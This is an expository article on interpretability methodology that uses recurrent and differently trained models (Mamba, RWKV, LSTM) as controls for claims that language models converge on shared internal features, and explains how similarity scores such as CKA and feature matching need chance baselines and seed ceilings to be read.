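# Non-transformer and differently trained models as controls for convergence claims

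## What a convergence claim says and what a control model can rule out

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its builders choose the network's structure and the text it learns from, and training then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights. Nobody specifies how the finished network should represent a date, a city or the number 47, so researchers have to examine it after training to find out. When they find the same internal pattern in many models, they often conclude that the task of predicting language forces models to learn it, and that future models will learn it too.

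A convergence claim is the conclusion that separately trained systems arrive at the same feature, geometry, mechanism or behaviour for some reason other than common descent. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, also speak of the universality hypothesis. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the idea that different networks may implement similar algorithms on similar tasks.

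Separately trained models, even from different companies, share much of their recipe, meaning everything their builders choose: architecture, training text, tokenizer, training objective, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and scale. A feature the models share may come from these shared choices. To test this, researchers use control models, which differ from the usual language model in a known part of the recipe.

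### Eight models that agree about numbers

A language model has a vector, or list of values, for each number it treats as a single unit. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, took these vectors from eight models in three families: Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. They put the vectors in numerical order, split them into regular waves with a Fourier transform, and ranked the waves by strength. All eight models had the same top 63. They chose 63 because it was the highest cutoff with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but random word pieces showed no comparable agreement. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, find that the dominant waves in language models repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

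This result does not by itself establish a fact about numbers, or about what any good predictor of text must do with them. Štefánik and colleagues note that they covered three model families, left out models above 30 billion parameters, and worked with English-centric models, although Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands. A separate and bigger problem is how much else the eight models have in common.

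### What the models share besides the feature

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or groups of digits, rather than as letters. A tokenizer, a program the builders fix before training, cuts the text into tokens, and each token in its vocabulary gets its own vector. The Llama 3 tokenizer gives every integer from 0 to 999 a single token, so 472 is one token and 4721 is split into several. Developers sometimes reuse each other's vocabularies. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 uses a vocabulary borrowed from cl100k, the tokenizer OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that Phi-4 uses tiktoken, the OpenAI software that includes cl100k, with a vocabulary padded to 100,352 entries. The OLMo 2 and Phi-4 families may well cut most text the same way.

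The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For nearly all large language models, it is the error in predicting the next token from the tokens before it. Nothing in this objective is specific to arithmetic or geography, so a model learns about either because doing so lowers the prediction error on the training text, or as a side effect of lowering it. OLMo 2's main training stage uses about 3.9 trillion tokens of text, more than 95% of it from the web.

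All three families are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier text. At each token, a layer scores every earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to mix in information from those tokens. The model keeps a separate record of each token and can go back to any of them, but the work this takes grows with the length of the text. The families share even small settings. For example, Walsh and colleagues raised a constant in OLMo 2's encoding of token positions from 10,000 to 500,000, the same value as in Llama 3.

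A recurrent model keeps no such record. It carries the past in a state of fixed size, updates the state at each token, and has only that state to go on later. The LSTM, from 1997, is the classic design; Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet are recent ones. In Mamba, which belongs to a subfamily called state-space models, Wang and colleagues write the update as

h_i = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i)

where h_i is the state after token i, c_i is the input from that token blended with the few just before it, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The first term sets how much of the old state survives, and the second writes in something new. Anything that falls out of the state is gone.

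Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In OLMo 2 the attention step is h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), which adds a rescaled attention output to the incoming vector x. Because x itself is kept, later layers can use what earlier layers added. Mamba also has a residual stream, so comparing it with a transformer varies attention but not the residual stream.

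The eight models come from three families that have a good deal in common. Studies of errors also find similarities across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) associates such correlations with a shared developer, a shared base architecture and similar size. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. These results make it hard to count ten models as ten independent observations, but they concern behaviour and do not show where any internal feature comes from.

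### Four explanations for a shared feature

Suppose a feature turns up in every transformer anyone checks. One possible explanation is that the task requires it. Perhaps no system, whatever its design, can predict text about quantities well without keeping track of last digits. Most people have this explanation in mind when they make a convergence claim, and it is the only one of the four that justifies confident predictions about very different future systems.

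The statistics of shared data may also produce the feature, whether or not it is useful. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in a training corpus and found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the counts alone, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. The task and data explanations are easy to confuse because the training objective is to predict the text. But training on a corpus with different statistics should change the feature if the data explanation is right, and preserve it if the task explanation is right.

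The feature may instead come from another part of the recipe, such as attention, the tokenizer, the optimizer or the residual stream. In that case, it is an effect of how people currently build models and could disappear when the design changes, even if every model today has it.

Finally, the models may share the feature by descent, meaning that one model's weights or outputs were used to make another, as when a company fine-tunes an existing model or trains a small one to imitate a large one. A copied feature is no evidence about why networks develop it, however many copies there are. Descent through outputs is hard to rule out. OLMo 2's second training stage includes synthetic mathematics text, a kind of text that developers often generate with other language models, and ordinary web pages now contain model-written text too.

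*The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers three possible causes for the correlated errors it reports: overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture. More than one of these can hold at once, and because the paper tests three commercial transformers, its results can't show which ones do.

### The types of control

A control is most informative when it differs from the model it is compared with in one part of the recipe and matches it as closely as possible in the rest. Wang and colleagues compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model that has 130 million parameters. Both use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. But Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Wang and colleagues also point out that changing the architecture introduces every difference that a new random seed would, since two architectures can't start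 from the same weights. Part of any gap between the two models is therefore the ordinary difference between two training runs.

The table runs roughly from the controls most like a standard transformer to those least like one.

| Control | What it varies | What it usually leaves shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same transformer, new random seed | Starting weights, order of the training text | Everything else |
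| Recurrent model made by converting a trained transformer | How the model carries the past | Weights or outputs of the original, so descent remains possible |
| Modern recurrent model trained afresh on the same text (Mamba, RWKV) | How the model carries the past | Text, tokenizer, objective, residual stream |
| Plain LSTM trained on the same text | How the model carries the past; no residual stream | Text, tokenizer, objective |
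| Static word vectors: one fixed vector per word, computed from neighbouring words | Nearly the whole network, and the objective | The kind of text, sometimes the very same text |
| Raw token counts | No training at all | Text, tokenizer |
| Language models trained from scratch on separate corpora | Text, often the tokenizer | Architecture, objective, the world the texts describe |
| Vision-only networks | Kind of data, objective, no text tokenizer | Often the transformer; the world in the pictures |
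| Genome and molecule models | Subject matter, with no ordinary language in the data | Often the architecture and a similar prediction objective |

None of the listed controls varies every factor at once. Even a vision-only network, seemingly the most different of them, is often a transformer. When it is, it is a good test of whether language text is responsible for a feature, but it can't show whether attention is.

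### A worked example with invented numbers

The calculation below uses made-up probabilities to show how much evidence each observation provides. Each probability is the chance of finding some feature in a given model if one explanation were true and the others false.

| Model examined | If the task requires it | If attention produces it | If the shared text produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another transformer, same text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
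| Recurrent model, same text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, unrelated text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If "task" and "attention" start out equally likely, the odds between them are 1 to 1. Each observation multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. Finding the feature in a transformer has probability 0.9 under both, so it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1. Finding it in ten transformers, or a thousand, is evidence against a fluke in one training run, but the odds between "task" and "attention" stay at 1 to 1.

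Suppose the feature is then found in one recurrent model. The ratio is 0.9/0.1, so the odds go from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1 in favour of the task, a shift that no number of transformers could produce. The odds between "task" and "shared text" don't change, because both models were trained on the same text and the ratio is again 0.9/0.9. Shifting those odds by a factor of nine requires a model trained on unrelated text, as in the last row.

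In real cases, nobody knows the probabilities, and the explanations can combine. The calculation is still useful for reading this literature because it shows that an observation, however striking, is evidence for one explanation over another only if the two would have predicted different results.

### How separate can training text be?

Large models are not trained on unrelated text. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) defend a strong convergence claim based on 44 models, 25 for images and 19 for language. Their claim is a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks approach one statistical model of reality. They concede in an appendix that fully independent training data is unattainable at the scale of current foundation models. Most of their language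 models (they name Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo) draw on overlapping collections that include Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. They use "independently trained" to mean that the models differ in architecture, objectives, optimization and data curation, and they do not claim that the training data are disjoint.

They argue that shared data cannot fully explain the agreement between models, and they have some evidence. Their measure tests whether the direction from one input to another agrees between two models after a rotation has aligned them. Untrained networks score close to zero, so architecture alone does not produce the agreement. Architecture could still shape what training produces, which is the "attention" explanation. They also find agreement between models trained on quite different image collections, and between image models and language models, where direct overlap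 is small. This last comparison is the strongest evidence of the three, though the average score falls from 0.73 between two language models to 0.31 between a vision model and a language model. The drop could equally reflect the loss of shared text or the different information in a picture and its caption. Shang and colleagues call separating shared training data from shared structure in the world an open question, and that seems right.

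### Presence counts for more than absence

If a control model has a feature, the part of the recipe that was changed is not *necessary* for it. For example, finding the feature in a recurrent model shows that attention isn't required. Attention may still play a role in transformers, since two systems can develop the same feature in different ways. Fu and colleagues describe two ways models can develop number features, through training on ordinary text or on long addition.

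Failing to find the feature is much harder to interpret, because the varied part may matter or the control may be weak, small or badly trained. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the recurrent model is so poor that it would have the feature only 30% of the time even if the task required it, and 10% of the time if attention produced it. Finding the feature would still triple the odds of the task explanation. Not finding it would multiply those odds by 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, which would lower the probability of the task explanation from 50% to about 44%. With a good control, using the probabilities from the table, the same failure would lower it to 10%.

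Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text, then used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on each model's number vectors, to predict each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's vectors scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10, while the LSTM's stayed near chance. Gated DeltaNet, which is also recurrent, scored 95 and 78, so recurrence does not prevent a network from organising numbers this way. Without that third model, the LSTM's failure might have been attributed to recurrence. The LSTM was smaller than the transformer, with 232 million parameters to 320 million, but cutting it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference to the result. Adding residual connections, which gave the LSTM the residual stream it had lacked, raised its scores to 85 and 39, so the missing residual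 stream accounted for much of the failure.

Even the failed LSTM had the waves at periods 2, 5 and 10. The Fourier test detected the feature in it, but the probe did not.

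## How similarity between models is scored, and what chance would give

Fu and colleagues' LSTM shows that a finding of convergence can depend on how researchers measure it. Many studies compare two models with a single score from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret on its own because a score of 0.6 can be close to the highest anyone could expect or close to what two unrelated models would get by chance.

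### Three common scores

To compare two models, researchers feed both the same n inputs and record their activations, the internal values each model computes. The first model's activations form a table X, with one row per input and one column per dimension. The second model's activations form a table Y, with rows for the same inputs but possibly a different number of columns.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment, or CKA, as a way to compare networks. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

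CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. For each model, build a square table of dot products between every pair of inputs, so that pairs with similar vectors get large entries. CKA is the cosine between the two square tables. If each model had only one dimension, it would be the square of the ordinary correlation.

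Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. This is sensible because there is no reason to expect two models to store the same information along the same axes or at the same scale. Stretching one direction more than the others does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change can't distinguish between any two representations in which the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as inputs.

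CKA also gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. A few of these directions can determine the score, so two models can have a high CKA and still differ a lot in the directions with less variation. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The classifiers distinguished 10 classes, and their next-to-last layers, which had 64 units each, shared about 10 dimensions.

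Neighbour overlap uses much less of the geometry. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and count how many appear in both lists:

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10, an input that has three of its ten nearest neighbours in common across the two models contributes 0.3. Rotation, uniform scaling and any other change that preserves the neighbour lists leave the score unchanged. The score doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or how distant inputs are arranged. Two models could place the same animals nearest to a cat even if one places animals as a group closer to plants and the other places them closer to vehicles.

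The third score compares individual features. A feature here is anything with one value per input, such as a single neuron. For feature i in one model, with values v_i, the best-match correlation is

ρ_i = max over j of corr(v_i, w_j)

where w_j runs over every feature in the other model. Correlation ignores each feature's average level and scale. Unlike the other two scores, this one does depend on rotation if the features are neurons, because rotating a layer mixes its neurons together. The score also runs in one direction. Several features in the first model can have the same best match, and the second model can have features that match nothing in the first.

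### What chance gives

The usual way to find a chance baseline is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one sentence are paired with the other model's activations for a different sentence. Any remaining similarity cannot come from the two models responding alike to the same input. Shang and colleagues used another baseline, comparing untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that untrained networks were much less similar to either.

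The baseline has to include every step of the analysis, and best-match correlation contains a step that is easy to overlook. Someone who searches thousands of candidates and keeps the best one will find a decent match even if all the candidates are unrelated to the target. With n independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated features is usually within about 1/√n of zero. The largest of M such correlations is roughly

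√(2 ln M / n)

The table gives the result for a few values.

| Unrelated candidates, M | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| 32,768 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The formula gives slightly high values (a more exact version would lower the bottom row by about 12%), but the pattern is right. The number of samples has a large effect, while the number of candidates has a smaller effect than one might expect. Studies of language models often use a million tokens or more, which would seem to eliminate the problem.

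Tokens are not independent samples, because a model's activations depend heavily on which token it is reading, and common tokens recur constantly. Suppose a text of a million positions uses only 100 different tokens, all equally common, and every feature in both models responds only to the current token, each in its own arbitrary way. Each feature then has only 100 values, each repeated 10,000 times, and the comparison behaves as though n were 100. Searching 32,768 such features for the best match would turn up a correlation of about 0.46, instead of the 0.005 expected from a million independent samples. Real text has many more than 100 different tokens, but a few of them, such as "the" and the comma, fill a large share of the positions.

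Token identity can also produce very close matches that mean little. If both models have a feature for the comma, the two features will correlate almost perfectly, but this shows only that both models detect commas. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of a transformer with Mamba, most pairs with correlations near 1 are features that fire on a single token.

### What a new seed gives

The other reference point is the seed ceiling, the score between two models that differ only in random seed. Since changing the architecture also means changing the seed, models trained with different recipes should score no higher than about this.

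The maximum similarity to expect between individual neurons is low. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and found every neuron's best match in each of the others. As a baseline, they mixed the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, approximately a rotation, and repeated the search. They call the difference between the two results the excess correlation. This is a good baseline for neurons because the mixed features come from the same text, carry the same information about tokens, and go through the same search for a maximum.

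In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with about 4% in the small one. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled place to put the threshold, although *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up that tracks neurons through training, also uses 0.5. If a comparison of a transformer and a recurrent model found that 1% of neurons matched, that would not by itself refute universality, because models that differ only in their random seed may match no better.

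For CKA the ceiling can be much higher, and comparing networks trained from different seeds can also test the measure itself. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different seeds. With linear CKA, the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth 99.3% of the time. With the older measures they tried, which use canonical correlation, this was true between 1% and 15% of the time. Someone using those older measures might have concluded that the networks had little in common.

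How a similarity score should be read depends on both the chance baseline and the ceiling, which is the best available result. As an example with invented numbers, if the baseline is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, a score of 0.60 is an eighth of the way from baseline to ceiling. If the baseline is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.65, the same score is more than nine tenths of the way.

### How width and depth inflate the score

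Researchers have often reported that larger models are more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this trend comes from the scores themselves, because larger models are wider and deeper.

A model's width, d, is the number of dimensions in its activations. When two representations are unrelated, each dimension of one still has a small accidental correlation with each dimension of the other. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so they can't cancel out, and wider models have more of them. Gröger and colleagues prove that when d is small compared with the number of inputs, n, the resulting baseline grows in proportion to d/n. In the simplest case, where all d dimensions are independent and vary equally, the baseline in their setup works out to about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for 192 dimensions,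 0.50 for 1,024, and 0.89 for 8,192. Real models concentrate their variation in fewer directions, so their baselines should be lower, but two unrelated models can still have a fairly high CKA.

Using more inputs makes the similarity score more accurate, but widening the models makes it less accurate, even when the models do share something. Gröger and colleagues construct a case where the true CKA is fixed below 1, and show that the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs held constant. Kornblith and colleagues had reported that CKA between image networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, and concluded that wider networks learn more similar representations. They may be right, but some of that rise could come from the measure.

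Neighbour overlap mostly avoids the problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1) at any width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

Depth inflates similarity scores by giving researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers were pure noise, and the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers per model than with 2. Width compounds this effect by raising the chance score of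 every pair. Neighbouring layers in a real model resemble each other, so the effective number of pairs is smaller than the full count.

### Building a calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues address this with a permutation test, which estimates the baseline from the activations instead of a formula. The test works as follows for a single pair of layers.

1. Compute the ordinary score, s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's table, so that each input lines up with the wrong partner, and compute the score again. Do this K times. They recommend at least 200.
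3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold τ that marks off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, there are 201 scores and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Rescaling leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged and sets any score that shuffled data could easily produce to 0. For example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.59 if the threshold is 0.02. The shuffles also give a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores that are at least the raw score s, divided by K + 1, where K is the number of shuffles.

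When the reported number is a maximum over layers, the shuffle test has to repeat the whole search. For each of 200 shuffles, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and keeps the maximum. The researcher then compares the real maximum with the 200 shuffled ones. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best is not enough, because the picking inflates the result again.

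In tests on random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, raw CKA rose with width even though the data had no shared signal, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. When a shared signal was added, the calibrated score detected it more often as the signal got stronger. The problem with width also appeared in real image models. Among models from the same family compared at a fixed 1,024 inputs, the threshold rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

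Calibration most affects measures that use the whole geometry, such as CKA and Procrustes distance (which rotates one model's vectors onto the other's and measures the remaining difference). When Gröger and colleagues calibrated scores for vision and language models, these global measures lost much of their upward trend with model capability, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. But a global measure can have a low baseline. Scores from representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two models' rankings of all pairwise distances, stayed near zero on unrelated data at every width.

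A calibrated score still uses a baseline of no relationship, which is a low bar for two language models given the same text. When Gröger and colleagues gave the same inputs to two unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA correctly stayed at zero, but those inputs were random numbers that never repeat, unlike tokens in text. An ordinary shuffle can pair one model's representation of "the" with the other's representation of "cat", so similarity that comes only from token identity counts as real similarity. Shuffling only among positions that hold the same token would test whether the models share anything more.

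The test also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that it needs modifying when inputs come in groups. If the inputs are tokens grouped by document, for example, the test would have to shuffle whole documents or shuffle tokens only within each document, depending on the research question.

### An alignment figure without a baseline

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compare Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a small transformer. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia, which would be strong evidence that attention makes almost no difference to what a model represents.

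Their features come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active directions, and each direction counts as a feature. Many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a timestamp or a word ending. Nagaraj and colleagues trained one for Mamba's middle layer, with 12,288 features, and used a public one for Pythia's middle layer, with 32,768. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded, for each feature, whether it was active on each token. Then they measured the Jaccard overlap between features:

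J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

Each Mamba feature is scored by its highest overlap with any Pythia feature. A feature counts as aligned if its score exceeds 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features meet that threshold. Of the other three, two score between 0.28 and 0.35, and one scores below 0.25.

On this scale, 1 means that two features are active on exactly the same tokens. The scores in the study range from 0.234 to 0.412, so even in the best-matched pair, both features are active on only 41% of the tokens where either one is. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds after looking at this range. "Aligned" therefore means near the top of the observed scores.

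It might still be well above chance, but they did not compute a chance baseline. The arithmetic is simple for two features that have nothing to do with each other. If one is active on a share p of tokens and the other on a share q, they coincide on pq of them, and the expected overlap is

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

| Share of tokens where the Mamba feature is active | Share where the Pythia feature is active | Overlap if unrelated |
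|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 57% | 57% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

If the features are active on 1% of tokens, an overlap of 0.35 is about 70 times what chance would give, so it is probably not a coincidence. If they are active on 57%, two unrelated features would already overlap at about 0.40, and nearly every "aligned" pair could be a coincidence. Keeping only the highest overlap (the last row) also favours Pythia features that are active almost all the time. One such feature could be the best match for thousands of Mamba features.

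The paper doesn't report how often the features are active, so a reader can't tell which row applies. Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be active rarely, which counts in the study's favour. But Nagaraj and colleagues treat any value above zero as active, however small, which could make a feature with a narrow meaning seem active very often. It is also strange that no pair scores above 0.412, because if both models have features for single tokens, as Wang and colleagues' models do, some pairs should overlap almost completely.

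Of the three features that fall short, one responds most strongly to slashes in web addresses and another to the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba needs such landmarks because it has no attention to keep track of its place. But if the scores are due to chance, these three features could simply be active less often than the rest.

They caution that the thresholds describe the observed data and are not absolute standards. They also note that the larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more candidates to match, which may inflate the alignment, and that the smaller Mamba dictionary may force unrelated meanings into one feature. They argue that the second effect does not explain the mixed features they see in Mamba, but concede that this argument is qualitative and that only dictionaries of equal relative size would settle the question.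 Their evidence for the mixed features is a close look at one pair, which they present as a source of hypotheses.

One proposal for future work is to estimate chance by sampling random pairs of features. That would help, but it would set the baseline too low, because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates, while a random pair is a single draw. A fair baseline would come from shuffling the token positions in one model and repeating the entire search.

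## Mamba and RWKV compared with a transformer trained on the same text

Nagaraj and colleagues compared Mamba with a small transformer but did not calculate a chance baseline. Wang and colleagues had already compared the same two model families using both a chance baseline and a seed ceiling, so their study gives a clearer idea of how much attention affects the features a language model learns.

### The matched pair

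Both studies use Pythia, a family of transformers built for research. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile. They also use the same tokenizer, so both receive any sentence as the same sequence of tokens, and researchers can compare the models position by position.

Wang and colleagues mostly use Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which are closer in size than their names suggest. Pythia has separate tables for turning tokens into vectors and for turning the final vectors into predictions, which adds about 30 million parameters. Both models have a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Mamba has twice as many layers because a transformer layer contains both attention and a network that processes each token separately, while a Mamba block does both jobs at once.

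The match is good but not perfect, since Wang and colleagues do not claim to have matched the learning rate or other optimizer settings.

### Inside a Mamba block

At each token, a Mamba block reads the residual stream, r_i, and does the following.

1. It multiplies r_i by a matrix of learned weights to get x_i.
2. A local convolution blends x_i with the corresponding values for the three tokens before it. The blending weights are the same whatever the tokens are. A function called SiLU then pushes strongly negative values towards zero, which gives c_i.
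3. The block updates its state using the rule from the first section, h_i = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i).
4. It reads from the state: s_i = h_i(W_c c_i) + W_d ∘ c_i. In the first term, the current input determines what comes out of the state. The second term passes the current input straight through.
5. It computes a gate from the residual stream, g_i = SiLU(W_g r_i), and multiplies s_i by it entry by entry. Gate values near zero switch off parts of the output.
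6. It adds the result to the residual stream, so the new value is r_i + W_o(s_i ∘ g_i).

F_a determines how long information lasts in the state. An entry that keeps 90% of its value at each token has 35% left after ten tokens and about 0.5% after fifty. If it keeps 99.9%, it still has 95% after fifty. Because F_a depends on the input, Mamba can hold an entry almost steady through unimportant words and clear it when something new arrives.

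Information can therefore move between tokens through the convolution, which reaches back only three tokens, or through the state, which has to carry everything from further away.

### Matching features between the two models

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features, for a total of about 295,000 in Pythia and 590,000 in Mamba. They ran a million tokens through both models and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with a feature in any Mamba layer.

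They also calculated two ceilings. For the first, they matched Pythia's features against those of another Pythia trained from a different seed. For the second, they matched them against features from a new set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia, which shows how consistently the method finds the same features in one model.

In the October 2024 version of the study, which uses OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Wang and colleagues report averages of 0.74 for Mamba, 0.76 for the other seed and 0.81 for the second set of autoencoders. The version published at ICLR 2025 uses a different collection, SlimPajama, for its main result and has lower averages. It also repeats the comparison under several other conditions.

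| Condition | Mamba | Pythia, other training run | Same Pythia, new autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama (main result in 2025) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| SlimPajama, twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SlimPajama, a different type of autoencoder | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| SlimPajama, models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

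The score for Mamba ranges from 0.643 to 0.792 depending on the text, the autoencoders and the size of the models, so a single value means little by itself. The gap between Mamba's score and the other Pythia's varies much less, from about 0.02 to 0.055. It is largest for the larger models, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

For a chance baseline, they matched Pythia's features against a random autoencoder with the same number of features and the same sparsity as Mamba's. From 16 repetitions, they estimated a less than 1% chance that the average would exceed 0.196. Mamba's main score is about 92% of the way from that threshold to the score for the other seed.

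The same pattern mostly holds for individual features. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scores within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. For 90% of them, the Mamba score minus the Pythia score is between −0.23 and 0.07, so the drops in Mamba are larger than the gains.

Raw neurons match far less well. In the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues report almost no sign of similarity. The 2025 figures are less extreme, with an average of 0.291 against 0.078 for a random baseline, and just under 15% of neurons above 0.4. The poor match is weak evidence that Mamba and Pythia differ, because Mamba has no exact equivalent of a transformer's neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons match even between transformers that differ only in seed.

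Matching features also tend to appear at the same relative depth. A feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually has its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24, even though the search covered every layer. The main exception is in the early layers, where Mamba's first five mostly match Pythia's first two. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba uses a larger share of its layers for simple features.

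### The replication with RWKV

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M, another recurrent model trained on the Pile. The next table gives the average best-match correlation in each direction.

| Features taken from | Best match in Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Best match in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (other seed) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | not applicable | 0.71 |
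| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | not applicable |

If the way a model carries forward information from earlier tokens strongly affected its features, Mamba and RWKV should resemble each other more than either resembles Pythia. Mamba's features match Pythia's slightly better than they match RWKV's. RWKV's features match Mamba's better than Pythia's, but that comparison favours Mamba, which has more layers to search than Pythia.

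RWKV's features have poor matches in both other models, while Mamba's features have good matches in RWKV. This could happen if RWKV's autoencoders produced many noisy features that correspond to nothing. In the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues suggest that autoencoder training or some unknown factor may explain RWKV's lower scores, and decline to conclude that Mamba is more like a transformer than RWKV is. A second RWKV trained from another seed would help, because we can't tell how low 0.49 is without knowing how well two RWKV models match each other.

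### Why the closest matches say the least

More than a quarter of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These are mostly the single-token features mentioned in the previous section, for words, prefixes, digits or punctuation marks. More complex features usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, one Pythia feature responds to kinds of intellectual work, such as hymns and treatises. Its best match in Mamba, with a correlation of 0.355, responds to long words connected with books, videos and events. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 have no recognisable pattern.

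Matching single-token features are weak evidence that the task imposed them, because the models share a tokenizer. Both models receive a comma as the same token, with its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. Predicting text well requires telling commas from other tokens, but the tokenizer determines what counts as a token. For example, a model whose tokenizer splits every number into digits never receives 472 as one token, so it can't have a single-token feature for it.

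Matching comma features would almost certainly appear whether the task, the shared text or the shared tokenizer caused them, so finding them is little evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

Complex features would be better evidence than simple ones, but they match less well even between two Pythias trained from different seeds, apparently because two features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues therefore take the difference between the cross-architecture and cross-seed scores to cancel out the effect of complexity. The difference is small for most features, but most of those could be simple. Reporting it separately for complex features would show whether it is small for them too.

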